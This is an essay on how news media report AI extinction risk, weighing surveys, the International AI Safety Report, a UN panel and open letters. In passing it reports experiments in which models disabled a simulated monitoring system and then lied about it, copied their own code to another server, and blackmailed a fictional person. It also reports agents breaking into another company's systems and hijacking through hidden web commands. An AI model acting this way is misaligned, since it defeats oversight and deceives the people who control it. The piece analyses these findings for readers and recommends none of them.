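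The newspaper also moved from evidence to conjecture with little warning. One passage begins with real incidents in which AI systems got out of control, then describes research on models that seek power and avoid shutdown, and ends with a future AI that could "theoretically" see wiping out humans as necessary. Readers need to know that the evidence for power-seeking and shutdown avoidance comes largely from experiments. The summary above the article also attributed the 10% estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic", though the article itself attributed it only to Hubinger.

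Scripps News explained the disagreement better. After critics found fault with each method of killing, Soares replied that the method hardly mattered, because an AI that kept improving itself would think of strategies people can't imagine. Xing called this sort of argument "handwaving", and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said that scientific claims have to be open to disproof. The dispute is therefore about whether it is reasonable to expect a vastly more intelligent machine to find a method that nobody can specify in advance. More detail about viruses won't settle that, but a reader who understands the question can follow most of the public argument.

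One of the critics' examples needed a follow-up question. Khlaaf pointed out that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet, and that the computer worm Stuxnet damaged Iran's facilities only because it arrived on a USB drive. But Larsen had said that an AI could trick a person into physically building and releasing a virus, and it might also trick someone into carrying a USB drive into a nuclear facility. Brown didn't report whether Khlaaf had an answer to this.

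Neither story gave any survey figures. Scripps News wrote that "not everyone in the AI community subscribes to the doomsday story", which would be true whether almost everyone or almost no one did. Soares told Brown that he considers extinction the most likely outcome. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, only 26% of researchers put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 25% or higher, so he is more pessimistic than at least 74% of them. Neither Xing nor Khlaaf gave a probability, and their criticisms are compatible with anything from zero to several per cent.

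A passage written that autumn in line with the steps might read:

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on 9 September that he personally puts the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. He later said that the risk from today's models is low. His concern is superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than the cleverest people. Nobody has built it, and he says Anthropic does not yet have a plan for making it safe. The large surveys of AI researchers have not asked about the next ten years. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked roughly 1,500 researchers about a much longer period, and its question covered a permanent loss of human power as well as extinction. About half put the chance at 10% or more, and about a quarter at 25% or more. At most half could therefore agree with Hubinger, and the real share is probably much smaller. Nine out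 of ten invited researchers did not reply. AI systems have already acted against their makers' wishes. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. But killing everyone would take abilities that no AI has shown. Nate Soares, who thinks extinction is the most likely outcome and is far more pessimistic than most of the researchers surveyed, says a superintelligence would find methods that people cannot foresee. Eric Xing, who teaches machine learning and trained in microbiology, says warners have not shown how this could happen and that making a deadly virus can go wrong at every step. He did not say how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.

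This is much shorter than either article, so space would not have been an obstacle. It is also drier, and readers have to keep two questions apart in the second paragraph. An editor might reasonably cut the sentence about people who did not reply, but not the one about the broader question, because without that one the survey would seem to confirm Hubinger's figure. The statement that no AI has shown the necessary abilities needs a source, which an assessment report could provide.

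AI Impacts published its 2024 results in September 2026, so a reporter working on the day of Hubinger's post may have had only the 2023 survey, with its median of 5%. The reporter could have used either survey by giving its date and noting that it was conducted before the July break-ins.

### Where the method could fail

Reporters may lack the time and knowledge to do all this. Dunwoody argued that they only need to find out where scientists stand, not judge the science themselves. *Balance in science reporting*, a guide from New Zealand's Science Media Centre, suggests starting with published research and major peer-reviewed reviews, then consulting scientists who know the field but had no part in the work. It also tells reporters to check for conflicts of interest. In AI, excluding everyone with a conflict would rule out many of the best-informed people on both sides, so reporters will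 usually have to quote people with a stake and say what it is.

At least one general news site has done most of this. After covering the warnings from inside the AI companies, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reported how the wider field had answered the AI Impacts survey. It explained that the question covered more than extinction, gave the response rate and warned that the answers were more than 18 months old. Its headline was less careful. It says that the rebels at technology companies aren't the only ones who are afraid, but many researchers who gave 10% show little sign of fear. Still, the article shows that a newsroom can explain a survey properly within weeks of publication, and reporters can reuse the explanation until a newer survey appears.

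Labelling the evidence takes more knowledge than counting experts. *Should science journalists know science* reports that many critics blamed journalists for the MMR vaccine scare. One of them, Ben Goldacre, thought the scare would never have started if journalists had paid attention to the research. A reporter who understood none of that research could still have avoided the mistake by asking how many vaccine specialists believed the vaccine was linked to autism. AI researchers are too divided about extinction for a count to help reporters in the same way. A reporter on AI has to know, for example, whether a model in an experiment blackmailed a real person or a fictional one. This makes the objection stronger for AI than for the subjects Dunwoody had in mind.

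Survey numbers may also make guesses look like measurements. In September, Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction within a decade "seems not an unreasonable estimate", but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. A month earlier, Scribner reports, he had told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess". In Scientific American (2025), researchers who had studied AI and extinction doubted that such forecasts were much use to policymakers.

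But without the surveys, readers of the September stories saw only Hubinger's figure, which was just as much a guess and came from one person. A spread of guesses at least shows how little the experts agree. Reporters can also say where a probability came from. The Open University team got its 10% to 23% by running large numbers of climate simulations, using a model that critics can examine, while AI Impacts got its figures by surveying people.

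A survey result about a probability contains both the share of respondents and the probability they gave, and the two percentages are easy to confuse. Some articles misreported a 2026 study's projection that the Atlantic currents would weaken by 51% as a more than 50% chance that they would pass a tipping point, according to climatetippingpoints.info's *Is the AMOC closer to collapse than thought?* (2026). Similarly, 51% of AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, and a hurried reader could conclude that the chance is 51%. Writing "about half of researchers" and "one in ten" would avoid this.

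The Atlantic research is the most relevant case for the fear that reporting the majority view will hide a minority view that turns out to be right. In UA.News' *Study records 10% weakening of AMOC in 2004–2026*, Rahmstorf says that within five years he raised his own estimate of the risk from a few per cent to even odds. If he is right, readers who had dismissed the danger because most experts once did would have been badly served. Dunwoody's method allows reporters to include the minority, though, and Kerr had included the more worried scientists. Kerr could have helped readers further by explaining what evidence would change the majority's mind, such as measurements showing that the currents were weakening. The UA.News article reports that ocean buoys recorded a 10% weakening between 2004 and 2026.

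Reporters can also overcorrect. Rahmstorf complained to Keating of a "whiplash effect", in which the media present one study as proof that the currents are weakening and the next as proof that they aren't. AI coverage could easily swing the same way after each resignation or new model. Reporters are less likely to treat one event as a change in expert opinion if they say what most researchers thought when last surveyed, and then what has happened since.

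In AI, which minority needs protecting depends on the claim. People who are almost certain of extinction are a small minority of researchers, and those who put the chance at 1% or less are a larger minority. Either group could be right, and reporters can be fair to both without giving them equal time by including their reasons alongside their numbers.

Readers may also resent a reporter who ranks the views. Dunwoody expected them to "react badly" to a journalist who calls one position truer than another, and she warned that editors and audiences might suspect bias. She proposed reporting scientists' judgement instead of the reporter's. She tried this in an experiment with a story about how the brain recognises faces, and readers who learned which theory most scientists favoured were more likely to believe it. But few people have strong feelings about face recognition, so the experiment is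 weak evidence of how they would react on a subject that divides them.

With AI, readers could object to the choice of experts as well as to the ranking. Someone who distrusts the industry may suspect that a survey of AI researchers understates the risk because they profit from the technology. The same survey may seem exaggerated to a reader who thinks fear of extinction is a fashion among computer scientists. A reporter can't satisfy both, but can name the group surveyed and give the question it answered, so that each reader can decide how much to discount the result.

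## Can the International AI Safety Report serve as the reference point?

A climate reporter can look up the IPCC's conclusions before deciding how much weight a guest deserves. The closest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report, which a team led by Yoshua Bengio published in January 2025 and again in February 2026. Reporters can use it to check claims about what AI systems can do and what experiments have found. It is much less useful for the question that divides warners from dismissers, because its section on loss of control contains no probability of a catastrophe and no count of the experts who expect one.

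### Who wrote it and who backed it

At the AI Safety Summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments asked for a shared scientific account of advanced AI. The British government commissioned the report, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, and Britain's AI Security Institute houses the secretariat.

More than 30 people wrote the report's second edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) under Bengio and two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. The full draft then went to senior researchers, to people from civil society and industry (including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta), and to an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The writers adopted comments "where appropriate", so they could overrule any reviewer. Bengio, as chair,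 has "ultimate responsibility" for the report.

The introduction puts the writing team at over 100 experts, but that includes the advisory panel, whose members "provided technical feedback only". A reporter who said that 100 experts wrote the findings would overstate the number of writers.

Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominated an adviser. China, India, France and Britain are on the list, but the United States, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, is not. The governments did not endorse the report, though a hurried reader could think they had from a press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), in which the chair's office called it "backed by" the advisory panel. According to its disclaimer, the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of the chair or of the governments that supported its development.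 The clearest official support comes from a British and an Indian minister, who each wrote a foreword, though both praise the report's purpose more than any particular finding.

These descriptions don't amount to a claim of consensus either. Bengio and colleagues call their assessment "internationally shared" and acknowledge that contributors "differ on some points". Neither the acknowledgement nor the disclaimer names anyone who disagreed, so readers can't tell how many advisers objected or how much of the report they objected to.

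### Loss of control, and why experts disagree about it

Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. They leave aside the possibility that people will gradually hand over more decisions to AI.

For such a scenario to occur, an AI system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a position from which it could do damage, such as access to an energy grid or to large amounts of computing power. To undermine human control, the system would have to hide what it was doing, carry out long plans and keep running when people tried to stop it.

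Laboratory experiments have produced simple versions of some of these. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some models switched off a simulated monitoring system and then gave false answers about it. In at least one study, a model copied to a new server the code that researchers had told it was its own. But models could not reliably complete the practical steps needed to copy themselves in the real world, such as passing the identity checks for renting cloud computers. Bengio and colleagues conclude that current systems show "early signs of relevant capabilities" but are not capable enough to cause a loss of control.

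The International AI Safety Report explains that an AI system might misuse its abilities because it can acquire a goal that nobody intended. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned to reach that location rather than to collect the coin, and nothing in its training had revealed the difference.

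Expert opinion on how likely a loss of control is "varies greatly", according to the report. Some experts think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible. Others disagree, either because they think AI will never be capable enough or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Those reasons roughly match the positions Melanie Mitchell and Yann LeCun took in Toronto, so a presenter who had read this passage could have asked each of them a better question.

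The passage doesn't give the size of either camp, though. It uses "some believe" and "others think", as a balanced newspaper article would. Bengio and colleagues cite six sources for the view that extinction is plausible and four for the view that it isn't, but this shows only that both views have published defenders. A reporter who quoted the passage would still need the surveys of researchers to show how common each view is.

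### Three claims a reporter might check

A reporter can use the International AI Safety Report to check the claim that AI agents act outside their instructions, provided they separate three things the claim could mean. An agent may make a mistake, as agents often do on longer tasks. An outsider may hijack an agent by hiding commands in a web page it reads. Or the agent may pursue something its makers and users did not want, as in the experiment with the monitoring system. Bengio and colleagues document all three, but they add that current systems do not consistently show the abilities relevant to loss of control outside the laboratory. A guest who denied in February 2026 that agents ever disobey would have been wrong, and giving that guest half a programme would have been false balance. The report would also not have supported a guest who said that agents were routinely escaping their owners.

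The answer on biological weapons is the most useful of the three because the report covers both what researchers have measured and what they haven't. AI systems can explain how to obtain and build pathogens, and can help people who get stuck. In one test, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of specialists at finding faults in virology procedures. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a weapon.

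It is harder to establish whether such help makes an attack more likely. The best evidence comes from uplift studies, which compare people who have an AI system with people who have only the internet. Laws and treaties restrict work on real weapons, so researchers often use harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Earlier studies found little or no effect, but they were small and tested weaker models. A more recent study found that a model without its usual safeguards helped substantially. Anthropic probably ran that study on its own model, because Bengio and colleagues cite the same document for the result as for the company's decision about how to release Claude Opus 4. Some experts think most novices would still fail to get the equipment and regulated materials or to carry out the difficult procedures.

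A reporter could summarize this by saying that AI can already supply much of the knowledge needed to make a weapon, but that by the end of 2025 studies had not settled how much it helps a beginner to make one. That summary contradicts both a guest who says chatbots add nothing to a web search and one who says anybody can now start a pandemic. Had the CNN story included it, readers would also have learned that Eric Xing's point about the difficulty of making a virus has support but doesn't settle the matter.

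The International AI Safety Report gives no probability of extinction to compare with estimates such as Evan Hubinger's, which is more than 10% within ten years. Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control as having "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity", which is compatible with a probability of 0.1% or 50%. Even if the report gave a probability for loss of control, the probability of extinction could be different.

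The report helps readers judge how far today's systems are from the future ones that worry Hubinger. On loss of control, Bengio and colleagues state that "current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks". A reporter could quote this as a published assessment by people who take the danger seriously, but would need to date it, because "current" means late 2025.

### Compared with the IPCC

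The IPCC is the obvious model, and its authority rests partly on arrangements that the AI report lacks.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| What governments do | Approve the summary for policymakers line by line | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts |
| Who has the last word | Governments and scientific authors together, for the summary | The writers and the chair |
| How it expresses uncertainty | Terms with fixed meanings, so that "very likely" means at least 90% | Ordinary words such as "plausible" and "some experts" |
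| Literature | More than 14,000 works cited in the 2021 volume on physical science alone | More than 850 by the end of the chapter on risks |
| Time between full assessments | Five to eight years | About a year |

Line-by-line approval gives the IPCC's summaries unusual political weight. Delegates from oil exporters and from low-lying islands have to accept the same sentence, so none of them can easily call it the work of activists later. But negotiation is slow and sometimes weakens the wording. Bengio's team can publish a finding that a government dislikes, though that government can ignore it. This freedom from official editing is probably an advantage for a reporter who wants to know what scientists think, but it makes it harder to explain to a reader why anyone should trust this particular group.

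The fixed vocabulary matters more for false balance. The IPCC's 2021 statement about the Atlantic currents was marked "medium confidence", so a reporter could convey both the conclusion and how confident the IPCC was in it. A reporter can't do the same with the word "plausible", because one reader will take it to mean a serious prospect and another a remote one.

But copying the IPCC's scale would not remove the difficulty for extinction. Climate scientists can choose between "likely" and "very likely" because they have long temperature records and models they can test against them. Bengio's team would only be guessing if it had to choose between "unlikely" and "very unlikely", so leaving the number out may be more accurate. The team could sensibly use the scale for narrower claims, such as whether AI helps novices with laboratory work.

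The AI literature is also younger and smaller than the climate literature. Much of what anyone knows about the newest models comes from the companies that sell them, and Bengio and colleagues note that companies report some biological tests in little detail or withhold the results. Someone who doubts a company's test of an unreleased model often has nothing to examine, whereas a climate scientist who doubts a temperature series can usually get the data.

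### Evidence from before the incidents

A yearly report is fast by the standards of the IPCC but slow for AI. The second edition draws on evidence published before December 2025, so it doesn't cover the attack on Hugging Face or the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. By October, its evidence was about ten months old.

Bengio's team had already recognised the problem. It published an interim update in October 2025, and in an article about it the writers argued that AI was "advancing far too fast for a single annual report", according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). The first two editions were thirteen months apart, and the update came out nine months after the first and four months before the second. It therefore doesn't cover the events of mid-2026. Only a new update could, and since the team published one in October 2025, it could presumably do so again in another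 year.

Ten months matters more for some claims than for others. Bengio and colleagues note that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In July 2026 the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cited a doubling time of four to seven months. At those rates, agents in October 2026 would manage tasks roughly three to six times as long as they did at the report's evidence cutoff. The report's statement that current agents can't work on their own for long periods is therefore the kind that goes out of date first, and its conclusion about loss of control partly depends on that statement.

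Computer security shows how quickly this can happen. The February report mentions a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the flaws in real software. The UN panel reports that by the spring, new models had found many unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. One of these flaws had been in OpenBSD, which has a reputation for exceptional security, for 27 years.

Other parts of the report should stay accurate longer. The three conditions for loss of control, the reasons experts disagree and the obstacles to studying biological weapons didn't change in July. A reporter can rely on the report for these and add what has happened since. But a story written in October that cited the February report to say AI agents misbehave mainly in laboratories would mislead readers, even though the source is respectable.

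### A warner as chair

Bengio argued in Toronto that AI poses an existential threat, so dismissers have good reason to ask whether a report he is ultimately responsible for can be neutral between them and the warners. In his interview with Transformer, he spoke partly as the report's chair and partly for himself. He said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" and that policymakers now had to act. Reporters who quote him should make clear which role he is speaking in.

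The report doesn't read like an attempt to win that debate. It includes the reasons for thinking extinction implausible, concludes that today's systems can't cause a loss of control, and puts no number on the danger, although Bengio, its chair, has a strong view of it. His influence may show more in the choice of subjects. The section on loss of control is the longest of the eight on particular risks, though only by a page. The remedies mentioned include AI that makes predictions without acting on its own, an approach that Bengio's own organisation, LawZero, is pursuing. A company chief who chaired such a report would face criticism for a similar mention of the company's product, and the same standard should apply to Bengio.

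Some of the other writers also come from organisations that exist because of worries about advanced AI, such as Apollo Research and SaferAI, so Goldman's caution about counting people who think alike applies to them.

People with different starting points also took part. Sayash Kapoor was in the writing group and Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser. The two Princeton computer scientists wrote *AI Snake Oil*, which criticises exaggerated claims about AI. Thomas Dietterich, who refused to answer AI Impacts' survey, was also a senior adviser, as were prominent warners such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. LeCun and Mitchell aren't among the named writers, senior advisers or informal reviewers, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares aren't either. Sceptics therefore had a chance to object before publication, though being listed doesn't mean they agreed with the result, since the disclaimer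 covers them too.

The report's scope is a separate problem that an impartial chair would not solve. The second edition covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of what AI can do. It mentions benefits briefly and drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the first edition included. This need not distort its account of any single risk, but the table of contents reflects a decision about scope, so reporters can't rely on it to judge which dangers matter most.

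Governments nominated the advisers, but this is a weaker objection because the advisers could only comment. Governments have far more power over the IPCC's summaries, and few people conclude that ministers dictate climate science. The absence of the United States is a bigger problem, because it gives American readers who distrust international bodies one more reason to disregard the report, whatever its quality.

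### The UN's panel

The UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. They were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates in 140 countries, according to Shein (2026) in *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026.

The report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI suits reporters better than Bengio's in two respects. It claims "a broad consensus among its members", though no member has to endorse every point, and it covers health, education, farming and work as well as dangers. The panel calls its analysis "balanced", meaning that it judges the evidence "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism", which is close to what Dunwoody wanted from reporters.

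The panel's answers on the three claims resemble those in the February report. The panel found no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes don't. It found that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but that the extent of the risk remains "poorly understood". Its mandate excludes military uses, so it can't assess what a state's weapons programme might do with the same tools. In its executive summary, the panel warns that the gap between rapidly improving AI and the means of managing it "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but again gives no probability.

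The UN panel's agreement with the February report adds some confidence, but much less than agreement from a group that had started from scratch, because the two assessments are far from independent. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and two of its other members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to his report. The panel also cites that report as a source for several of its main statements, including the warning that evidence about AI may arrive too late for governments to use.

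The coverage of the UN report shows how a chair's opinion can be reported as a finding. In the press release, as quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Shein presented this as the "startling conclusion" of the assessment itself. The executive summary's sentence about guarantees is narrower and concerns whether agents will violate instructions. Bengio's version is still a modest claim that even LeCun could accept, because a lack of guarantees is compatible with any probability above zero. A headline about scientists warning of catastrophe makes this claim sound like a forecast.

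The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans shorter briefs on urgent subjects, and its next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report* page. Those briefs could update reporters between annual reports, as Bengio's interim update did in 2025. The preliminary report came out less than two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so it is no more current on that attack than the February report.

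### Signatures and the missing denominator

When no assessment covers a question, reporters often turn to open letters. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that there is "a real risk" of AI development accelerating beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to pace automated AI development. The signatories include Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

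The number can't be read as a survey result, because the statement doesn't show how many people had the chance to sign, whereas AI Impacts knows how many researchers it invited. The signers would be 23% of 5,000 employees but less than 6% of 20,000. Even the true share wouldn't measure opinion, because some employees may decline to sign for fear of annoying a manager or because they think Washington is the wrong place to ask.

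People who sign the same statement can also hold different beliefs. John Schulman of Thinking Machines said he signed to help establish "common knowledge" that companies and countries might need to coordinate. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race" and of what people must do "to survive". The statement asks for the means to slow development, but it does not ask anyone to slow it yet or mention extinction. A reporter who counted all 1,171 signatories as warners would attribute Gao's fears to people who endorsed something much milder.

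Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and others published a joint paper in September 2026 that has a similar limitation. Its authors include academics and senior people from rival companies, so it is harder to dismiss as the view of one faction, and it offers an argument as well as a list of names. But its authors chose to write together, and Pachocki and Clark had already signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so counting the two documents separately would count some people twice.

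Such statements are good evidence against the claim that nobody serious holds a view. After July 2026, a dismisser could no longer accurately say that only outsiders worry about losing control of AI, because some of the people in charge of building it had signed a statement of that worry. Showing that most of their colleagues share it would require a survey.
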